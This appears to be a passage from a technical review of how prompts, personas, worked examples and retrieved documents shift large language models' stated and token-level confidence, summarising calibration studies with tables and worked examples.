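All three measures also depend on marking the answers correctly. In a study of four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Cacioli found that an automatic scorer missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed when the right answer was inside a longer sentence. Correcting the marks raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on trivia questions from 43% to 56% and moved the model from first to third in how informative its confidence was. Adding a document or an instruction can also change the length of answers, and such a scorer would then show a change in accuracy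 that never happened.

### When pooling hides the problem

Suppose a model always gives a confidence of 0.7. It is right 90% of the time with good documents and 50% of the time with misleading ones, and the two cases are equally common.

| | Good documents | Misleading documents | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| ECE | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
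| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pooled ECE is 0 because underconfidence in one context cancels overconfidence in the other, and they cancel exactly only with this mix of documents. If 10% of the documents were misleading, pooled accuracy would be 86% and the model would look underconfident by 16 points. If 90% were misleading, it would look overconfident by 16 points, even though its behaviour in each context would be the same.

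Suppose the model learns to give a confidence of 0.9 with good documents and 0.5 with misleading ones. Its confidence now matches its accuracy in both contexts, but the pooled ECE is still 0. The pooled Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.17. The pooled AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.74, but the AUROC within each context stays at 0.5 because the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones among questions with the same kind of document. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by calculating AUROC within a single condition.

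Overconfidence and underconfidence also cancel out in real data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a pooled ECE of 0.073 on 1,065 decisions by a model called Laya. Calculating ECE separately for each type of decision and averaging the results gave 0.143. Laya was underconfident by 0.05 on the largest group, which had 681 decisions, and overconfident by 0.22 on another. Some of the increase in ECE may be small-sample bias, since the average gives a group of 25 decisions the same weight as one of 700. Repeating the calculation on random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the increase comes from this bias.

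Multicalibration means calibration within every group, including groups that overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) is one attempt to achieve it.

### When accuracy changes too

Confidence should change only as much as accuracy does, so a test can subtract the change in accuracy from the change in confidence. If a document raises average confidence from 60% to 80% and accuracy from 50% to 80%, the difference is −10 percentage points, so the document removed 10 points of overconfidence.

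One way to remove the effect of accuracy is to keep only questions that the model answers correctly in both contexts. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) did this with Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-80B on four question sets. Relevant documents significantly raised the average log probability per token in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, none of them on Natural Questions.

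This design shows that documents can raise confidence even when the correctness of the answers stays the same. It can't show whether the rise was excessive, because higher confidence in a correct answer is always an improvement. Testing for excessive confidence also requires the questions that the model got wrong.

### Which answer the confidence belongs to

When context changes the model's answer, "the model's confidence" becomes ambiguous, because a study can track confidence in the first answer, the current answer or the true answer. In the earlier example, a model gave Rome a probability of 0.73 of being the more northerly city, then switched to New York after reading a paragraph of invented latitudes. The table adds the opposite case, in which the model starts with New York and switches to Rome after reading accurate latitudes.

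| Confidence in | False paragraph, Rome to New York | True paragraph, New York to Rome |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer | 0.73 → 0.05 | 0.73 → 0.05 |
| The current answer | 0.73 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.95 |
| The true answer | 0.73 → 0.05 | 0.27 → 0.95 |

Only the last row distinguishes the harmful paragraph from the helpful one. Using it requires knowing the correct answer and obtaining the model's probability for that answer even when the model chose another. Users see the current answer, so the model's confidence in it matters most for deciding whether to rely on the model. Confidence in the first answer is the natural choice for measuring how easily new text moves the model away from that answer.

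*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) gives five rules for what should happen to a model's confidence when someone adds a document to its context. The rules take into account whether the model's answer changes, and they assume that the document is factually correct.

| Answer | Document | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Supports it | Fall |
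| Unchanged | Contradicts it | Rise |
| Unchanged | Is unrelated | Stay about the same |
| Changed | Supports the new answer and contradicts the old one | Fall |
| Changed | Supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise |

On PopQA, a set of factual questions, irrelevant documents lowered the average uncertainty of Llama2-chat 7B, measured by entropy based on ten sampled answers, from 1.29 to 1.11. But on questions where the answer stayed the same, uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.91, so the overall fall must have come from questions where the answer changed. Someone who saw only the overall average might have wrongly concluded that irrelevant text made the model surer of its existing answers.

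Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by keeping the text that the model judges the same, as Kim and Kang did with answers. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) did this with unfinished reasoning. The same passages received higher stated confidence, on average, when extra context surrounded the problem than when the problem stood alone, so differences in the reasoning can't explain the gap.

### Hard and easy questions

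Calibration also varies with question difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, meaning that they committed to their main analyses in advance. They tested five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4) and six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B). Across six question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

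The gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely around the average. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-4o was 86% confident and 36% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, it was 79% confident and 93% right. These tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which they could vary difficulty alone.

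A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability:

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here k is the guess and r is the permitted error in years. Sᵢ is the chance that this person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. A wider range makes the question easier and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so LifeEval is a matched comparison in which the correct change in confidence is known.

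| Permitted error | Stated confidence | Actual probability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

Confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy, but not as far. Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect and have found it in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise. Confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when difficulty changes.

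The models differed greatly in how well they adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. On their scale, 0 roughly means that confidence fell as much as accuracy, and 1 means that confidence didn't change. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.05 and Claude Haiku 3 at 1.00.

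Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong evidence of specific table values in over 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard–easy effect remained in responses with no such evidence, but only 45 of those came from DeepSeek-R1 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

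The hard–easy effect complicates any study of helpful context, because a useful document makes a question easier. A straight line through the two rows of the LifeEval table gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. At an accuracy of 50%, the line predicts a confidence of 57%, which is 7 points too high. If a document raised accuracy to 90%, the predicted confidence would be 79%, which is 11 points too low. The model would go from overconfident to underconfident even if it had no special tendency to discount documents. A misleading document that lowered accuracy from 90% to 50% would move the model from underconfident to overconfident, which could look as if it relied too much on bad sources.

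To test whether documents affect a model's confidence apart from their effect on its accuracy, researchers can compare two sets of questions that the model answers equally well, one with documents and one without. For example, the model might get 90% of the questions right in each set. Accuracy can't explain a difference in confidence between these sets, so the difference must have another cause, such as the length of the prompt or the mere presence of a source.

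A question's difficulty has to be measured in the context where the model answers it. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines difficulty as the share of other models that get a question wrong. This measure is useful for ranking questions, but a document containing the answer can make a question easy for the model that reads it without changing that share.

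The same helpful document could also appear to shift calibration differently depending on how a study measures confidence, because some measures follow difficulty more closely than others. On two sets of competition maths problems, Bao and colleagues found that semantic entropy had a correlation of 0.51 with difficulty, compared with about 0.25 for the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. They tested semantic entropy on four open-weight models per set and next-token entropy on eight.

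## Wording, personas and worked examples in the prompt

A user can change a model's confidence without supplying any evidence about the answer, for example by adding a phrase of doubt to the question or telling the model to play an expert. Worked examples show the model what the task is, which justifies some change in confidence, but they also introduce biases unrelated to the question.

### Phrases of certainty and doubt

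In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) put one of fifty phrases, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", after a question and let the model complete the sentence. On 53 questions about capital cities, their main model, davinci (the largest version of GPT-3), was 14% accurate after "We realize it's" and 100% accurate after many other phrases.

Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time on average when the prompt contained a phrase of doubt and 40% when it contained a phrase of certainty. Most of the difference came from verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. The gap was smaller in GPT-4, which got 82% of trivia questions right after phrases of doubt and 79% after phrases like "I'm certain".

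GPT-3 was more accurate but slightly less confident after phrases of doubt than after phrases of certainty. When it answered a trivia question correctly, it gave the right answer an average probability of 53% after phrases of doubt and 55% after phrases of certainty. After phrases of doubt, it also spread the remaining probability more evenly over the alternatives. These averages aren't fully comparable, because GPT-3 answered different questions correctly after different phrases.

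Percentages in the prompt didn't predict accuracy any better. GPT-3 got 57% of trivia questions right after the phrase "I'm 90% sure it's". Changing 90% to 100% lowered the probability of the right answer in 21 of 28 combinations of phrase and question set.

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. In the part taken from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were about twice as common in answers as in questions. People who ask for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the answer often hedge out of politeness. A model trained on such text may associate expressions of certainty with writers who don't know the answer. This explanation fits the results,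 but confirming it would require training a model on text with a different pattern.

### Warnings and missing answers in medical questions

Newer models seem much less sensitive to such phrases, at least when the phrase is a warning and not the start of the answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams. The models got each question without a warning and with each of three increasingly strong warnings. The mildest said that some clinical details "may be incomplete". The strongest said that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if unsure.

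| Model | Accuracy, no warning → strongest | Stated confidence, no warning → strongest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% |

The warnings were false, because the questions still contained all their original details, and accuracy barely changed. Confidence that tracks accuracy should barely change either, though Tahermazandarani and colleagues see the steady confidence as a failure to register uncertainty. The clearer fault is that four of the five models were already overconfident without any warning, Mistral-7B by 49 percentage points.

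A second experiment changed the questions themselves, replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counting only that choice as right. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, Mistral-7B 24% and GPT-5 19%. GPT-5's stated confidence fell only from 81% to 69%, though its accuracy dropped by more than 60 points. GPT-4o's stated confidence fell from 91% to 86%. Mistral-7B's still averaged almost 100%, even though its logits gave its chosen options an average probability of 66%.

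The wording of the new option may have made these results look worse. Removing the right answer from the list doesn't remove any information from the question, so a model that knows the answer can notice that it is missing, but none of the options lets it report this.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, used the option "None of the other answers is correct" and told the models that such an option might be the right choice. On 200 MedMCQA questions, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash picked a wrong answer 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 62% to 81% for the three GPT models in the earlier experiment. On 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, the range was 6% to 18%. The models, the option and the instructions all differed between the two studies, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes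 from the newer models. Afrasyab didn't collect confidence scores.

A model's uncertainty about the original question may give some warning of these errors. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found that uncertainty on unaltered questions about medical images helped predict which answers would fail in a "none of the above" version.

### Estimating confidence without answering

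Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested whether asking for an answer and a confidence score together makes models overconfident. Their alternative, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), uses two separate prompts:

1. Show the model ten questions and ask how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10, without answering them.
2. Show it the same ten questions in a new prompt and ask only for the answers.

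The estimate is similar in purpose to P(IK), but it needs no training and works with any chatbot.

The nine question sets covered physics, chemistry and biology, each at high-school, college and expert level. Xu and colleagues compared AFCE with the ordinary method of asking for an answer and a confidence score for each question. They also tried a "quiz" prompt, in which the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, averaged over the nine sets. The published averages for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o are partly swapped, so these are recalculated from the individual results.

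| Model | One question at a time | Quiz, answers first | AFCE, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The quiz is the fairer comparison, since it also yields one number for ten questions. The main difference is that the model has to answer the questions first. All three models did better without answering first, which suggests that producing answers raises confidence. Xu and colleagues propose that answering interferes with judging difficulty, but they leave the mechanism open.

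AFCE mainly lowers confidence, which improves calibration on hard questions and worsens it on easy ones. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 48.5 with the ordinary method to 16.1 with AFCE. Llama-3-70B got 90% of college biology questions right, and its ECE on them rose from 1.4 to 17.1. On 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o went from severely overconfident (87% confidence, 31% accuracy) to moderately underconfident (25% confidence, 36% accuracy).

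One estimate for ten questions also can't show which of the ten answers to trust. A teacher could use it to decide whether a model is good enough to mark a whole chemistry test, but a medical tool that hides doubtful answers would need a score for each answer.

### Personas

Xu and colleagues used the same two prompts to study personas, roles the model is told to play. They asked each model to answer and estimate its score as an expert in the subject, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laypeople, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

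The models didn't answer like laypeople, so the low estimate was wrong as a measure of confidence in their own answers. It would be reasonable if it described how a real layperson would do. Instructions that begin with "You are an experienced physician" could likewise raise the confidence that a commercial service shows its users without improving its answers.

Demographic roles also affected confidence. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were underconfident in every such role, and more so when playing women than when playing men or non-binary people. GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied. The results for race are unclear, because the paper describes Asian personas as the most confident but elsewhere reports especially low confidence for them. All three models date from 2024, and the difference between GPT-4o and the other two suggests that the results may not apply to later models.

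### How worked examples bias the answer

A prompt for classifying film reviews might contain two worked examples, "Subpar acting" labelled "Negative" and "Beautiful film" labelled "Positive", followed by a new review. The probability the model assigns to each label then serves as its confidence in that label.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed how unstable these probabilities can be. They tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3, with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Reordering the same four examples could move the smallest GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 93%. With one pair of examples it scored 88.5%, and swapping the two lowered that to 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

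Part of the cause was that the model too often predicted labels that were more common in the examples. On questions that asked for a fact, half of the smallest GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four example answers, although the correct answer was among those four only a quarter of the time. On a task with 14 topics, the same model's accuracy fell from 36% with no examples to 26% with one, because it often repeated that example's topic.

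The order of the examples also mattered. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative review, the model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative, so the most recent label outweighed the most frequent one. The effect may not always favor recent examples. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an "anti-recency bias" on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. That bias faded as the number of examples grew from 3 to 20.

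GPT-3 was also biased toward label words that were common in its training text. On the 14-topic task, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the two topics were equally common.

Zhao and colleagues found that these biases mostly shift all the probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability above 0.5 for many negative reviews, but the probability was usually even higher for positive reviews. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made 94% of its decisions correct.

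### Contextual calibration

Finding the right cut-off normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, estimates it by replacing the new review with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give both labels a probability of 0.5. After the two example reviews above, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 0.618 and "Negative" 0.382. The method divides each label's probability by its value for the empty input:

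corrected scoreₖ = pₖ / pₖ(N/A)

Suppose the model gives a real review 0.55 for "Positive" and 0.45 for "Negative".

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| The review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| After division | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The prediction changes to "Negative". With two labels, the division subtracts a constant from the logit gap, here ln(0.618 / 0.382) = 0.48. The constant depends on the examples and their order, so one has to repeat the measurement for every prompt.

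Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs to make the estimate more stable. With four examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic rose from 61% to 86%, and the standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews with eight examples, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 54% to 82%, while the largest model's was already 95.6% and fell slightly to 95.3%.

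The choice of empty input still affects accuracy. In a test on film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man."

Zhao and colleagues note that, despite its name, the method doesn't aim to make confidence match accuracy. Subtracting a constant can correct a lean towards one label but not overconfidence about both, because lowering the probability of one label raises that of the other. The method also assumes that the labels are equally common. If 80% of the reviews on a website are positive, a model with no information about a particular review should lean towards "Positive", and the correction would remove that lean.

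*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) measures the bias differently, by letting the model generate its own inputs and labels after the examples and recording how often each label appears. Based on tests with 12 classification tasks and 12 models of up to 33 billion parameters, the paper attributes the instability mainly to wrong estimates of how common each label is. In terms of Bayes' rule, the examples distort the prior probability of each label more than the likelihood of the input given the label.

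### Calibration as the number of examples grows

More examples usually raise accuracy, but calibration can get worse before it improves. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the original LLaMA models zero to eight examples and used the probability of the answer token as confidence. The table shows LLaMA-30B's results on film reviews and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The CommonsenseQA examples included written-out reasoning.

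| Examples | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, ECE | CommonsenseQA, accuracy | CommonsenseQA, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.083 | 36% | 0.048 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.163 | 59% | 0.232 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.139 | 61% | 0.290 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.112 | 64% | 0.283 |
| 8 | 96% | 0.080 | 65% | 0.289 |

On film reviews, the ECE doubled with the first example and then slowly returned to its starting level. The error after one example must have been mostly underconfidence. With 93% of the answers right, overconfidence could add at most 0.07 to the ECE, which leaves at least 0.09 for underconfidence. The first example taught the model the task, but its confidence rose more slowly, over several more examples.

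Calibration did not recover in this way on CommonsenseQA, where the ECE stayed near 0.29 although accuracy rose to 65%. Zhang and colleagues found that many wrong answers on the reasoning tasks had high confidence. When the task was to sort news articles, the ECE fell from 0.261 to 0.043 after one example and then stayed low. A few examples therefore do not always harm calibration.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the number of examples matters apart from their content. LLaMA-7B classified 74% of film reviews correctly after one example, with an ECE of 0.098. Eight different examples raised accuracy to 95% and lowered the ECE to 0.064. Repeating a single example one way gave an accuracy of 82% and an ECE of 0.111, and repeating it another way gave 61% and 0.219. The second kind of repetition therefore made the model less accurate and more than doubled its calibration error compared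 with showing the example once, even though the copies contained no new evidence about the task.

Current models can read hundreds or thousands of examples, but research on such long prompts has mostly measured accuracy. *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (2024) cites tests in which Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with fewer than the maximum number of examples on over half of the benchmarks. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), going from 128 to 1,024 examples helped Qwen2.5-72B on two open-ended tasks but lowered its accuracy on two multiple-choice ones. If confidence kept rising while accuracy fell, the model would become overconfident, but neither result shows whether this happened. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) measures calibration in newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash,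 but gave that model only five to eight examples.

### Learning from examples as Bayesian inference

How fast should confidence rise as examples accumulate? Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a theory that gives an answer. To predict how a document continues, a model has to work out what kind of document it is. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model can infer that the text lists nationalities and continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues call the hidden theme a concept. The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it considers possible:

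p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over the concepts. Each example multiplies the odds between two concepts by a likelihood ratio, so the odds change exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose the text could list either nationalities or occupations, and the model initially gives nationalities a probability of 0.1. Each example is four times as likely in a list of nationalities as in a list of occupations. "Polish" has a probability of 0.9 in a list of nationalities and 0 in a list of occupations.

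| Examples | Probability of nationalities | Confidence in "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Confidence rises quickly and then levels off at 0.9. The first few examples remove the uncertainty about the task (epistemic uncertainty). The remaining 0.1 of uncertainty exists because Marie Curie was also a French citizen, and more examples about other people can't remove it. A model whose confidence kept rising towards 1 would be more confident than its evidence justifies.

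Xie and colleagues proved that, under several conditions, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. The training text must come from a mixture of simple statistical processes, and the model must have learned that mixture perfectly. Each example must also give more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural joins between examples. The joins are unnatural because real documents rarely list unrelated people one after another. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model assigns the right probability to its top answer.

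The theory does not easily explain some of the results above. A Bayesian learner with the right starting beliefs is calibrated, on average over tasks, after any number of examples, so one would not expect LLaMA's ECE to jump after one film review. The order of independent examples should not matter either, but it mattered greatly in GPT-3. Xie and colleagues saw order effects even in small networks they trained on artificial text built to match the theory.

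### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived a test that needs no knowledge of a model's starting beliefs. If the order of some observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner must give the next observation the same probabilities as any later one:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

This property, called the martingale property, implies that a model can't learn anything, on average, from data it has made up. Suppose 15 of 50 patients in a drug trial have recovered. A Bayesian learner that started with no preference for any recovery rate gives the next patient a 30.8% chance of recovering. If it invents a patient who recovers, its estimate for the following one rises to 32.1%, and if it invents one who doesn't, the estimate falls to 30.2%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by how often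 each case occurs, is still 30.8%. If a model's average estimate drifts as it generates more patients, its confidence is changing without new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

The experiments covered Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. In the simplest experiment, a model saw 50 random zeros and ones and continued the sequence. Most models passed over the next 25 values, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common over 100 values. When the numbers were drawn from a bell curve, every tested model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases.

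Falck and colleagues also checked how fast epistemic uncertainty shrinks. For a Bayesian learner, the spread of its estimates should halve when the number of observations quadruples. It shrank more slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the expected rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. The tests used very simple data. They rule out exact Bayesian inference, but no one would expect a trained network to be exact, and a small error at each step can add up over a long sequence. Falck and colleagues also suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on zeros and ones. If so, the failures would partly reflect that training rather than how language models generally learn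 from examples.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models are from Bayesian inference using log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually came next. A model's expected extra loss compared with a Bayesian learner equals the sum of the divergences between their predictions. Suppose the Bayesian probability of a label is 0.8. If an unlucky order of examples moves the model to 0.7, the expected extra loss is 0.03. If it moves the model to 0.3, the extra loss is 0.53, about twenty times as much. The order of examples can therefore have a real effect on a model's confidence while doing it little harm.

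Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a network that represents each token's position in the text. They also found that the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian learner's than to simple counting, especially with few observations, so the models avoid an extreme form of overconfidence. After three heads in three coin tosses, for example, simple counting gives heads a probability of 1, while one standard Bayesian rule gives 0.875.

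How Bayesian a model is may also depend on its training data. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that networks can learn to make the best Bayesian predictions in controlled settings, but that this ability comes from the training data, not the network itself. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to restore Bayesian behaviour after training by making the model's output depend less on the order of the examples and by discarding generated data that violate this behaviour.

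*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to ordinary questions. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Under the martingale property, its probabilities for the next answer should stay the same on average. If they do, they eventually settle, and the spread of their final values over many runs measures how uncertain the model was at the start.

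## Documents supplied with the question

Many chatbots look things up before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step puts documents in the context, so that the model can use them as well as its parametric knowledge, which is what it stored in its weights during training. A simple system works in four steps:

1. A developer splits a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, into short passages.
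2. A retriever, which is a search program, ranks the passages by how well they match the user's question.
3. The software puts the question and the top few passages into one prompt.
4. The model writes its answer from that prompt.

Researchers often use one of two retrievers, BM25 or Contriever. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Contriever uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, then picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. Neither checks whether a passage is true or contains the answer, so the model may receive any of four kinds of document.

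The table uses the question "When did the 2022 Winter Olympics end?" The question and the monobob example come from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*

| Kind of document | Example | Confidence in "20 February" should |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the right answer | The closing ceremony took place on 20 February. | Rise |
| On topic but insufficient | The monobob, a one-person bobsleigh event, made its debut at these Games. | Stay about the same |
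| Irrelevant | Sourdough bread rises slowly. | Stay about the same |
| Supports a wrong answer | The Games closed on 27 February. | Fall, and by more if the source is usually reliable |

### Calibration with real search results

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy when answering from search results. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. For each question, a model received three Wikipedia passages, reasoned step by step, and gave an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and Bamboogle, which ask for short factual answers, and StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions.

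All four models were badly calibrated. Averaged over the four question sets, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.409 for Llama with BM25 to 0.583 for the DeepSeek-Qwen model with Contriever. The ECE was lower on StrategyQA, between 0.17 and 0.27. This may be because its questions are yes-or-no, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time, which limits how overconfident it can be.

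Calibration error was even higher when Liu and colleagues asked the same questions without documents, so the poor calibration shouldn't be attributed to the documents. With a plain prompt, the four models' average ECE was between 0.54 and 0.68 without documents and between 0.42 and 0.52 with BM25 passages. Liu and colleagues suggest that related text may help a model detect gaps in its knowledge. A simpler possibility is that confidence was already high and the passages made more answers correct. Comparing accuracy and average confidence separately, with and without passages, would show which explanation is right.

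### Adding unhelpful passages to a good one

To find out which documents cause the damage, Liu and colleagues gave models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages, both of the same kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the unhelpful passages. The table shows averages over the four question sets and three positions of the supporting passage.

| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B, ECE | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | DeepSeek-Llama-8B, ECE | DeepSeek-Llama-8B, AUROC |
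|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| With two on-topic passages | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| With two passages supporting wrong answers | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Contradictory passages did by far the most harm. On Natural Questions and Bamboogle, the models' average confidence was close to what it was with only the good passage, so they seem to have picked one of the competing answers and been about as sure of it.

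On the same two question sets, irrelevant passages raised average confidence. Liu and colleagues think the models became more confident simply because there was more text. The effect on calibration was modest. In the DeepSeek model, irrelevant passages increased the ECE by less than the margin of error on every question set. AUROC fell more clearly, especially in Llama, whose confidence became a much poorer guide to which answers were right.

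Liu and colleagues call unhelpful passages the main cause of poor calibration in RAG, but their results support this only for contradictory passages. When the good passage was present, adding irrelevant or on-topic passages never raised the average ECE much above 0.16. Even when Llama received only irrelevant passages, its ECE was 0.27, compared with at least 0.41 for real search results. Real results may mislead models in ways that the synthetic passages don't.

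Token probabilities give different results from stated confidence. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran a very similar test on nine open-weight models with medical exam questions from MedMCQA. The good document explained the right answer, and the irrelevant ones explained other questions. Confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen option. The averages in the table combine the published accuracies with the average probabilities of right and wrong answers. They cover prompts with the documents placed between the question and the options.

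| Documents | Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-72B, confidence | Phi-3.5, accuracy | Phi-3.5, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 63% | 52% | 57% |
| Explanation alone | 93% | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| Explanation and two irrelevant | 90% | 80% | 86% | 95% |
| Three irrelevant | 45% | 64% | 39% | 83% |

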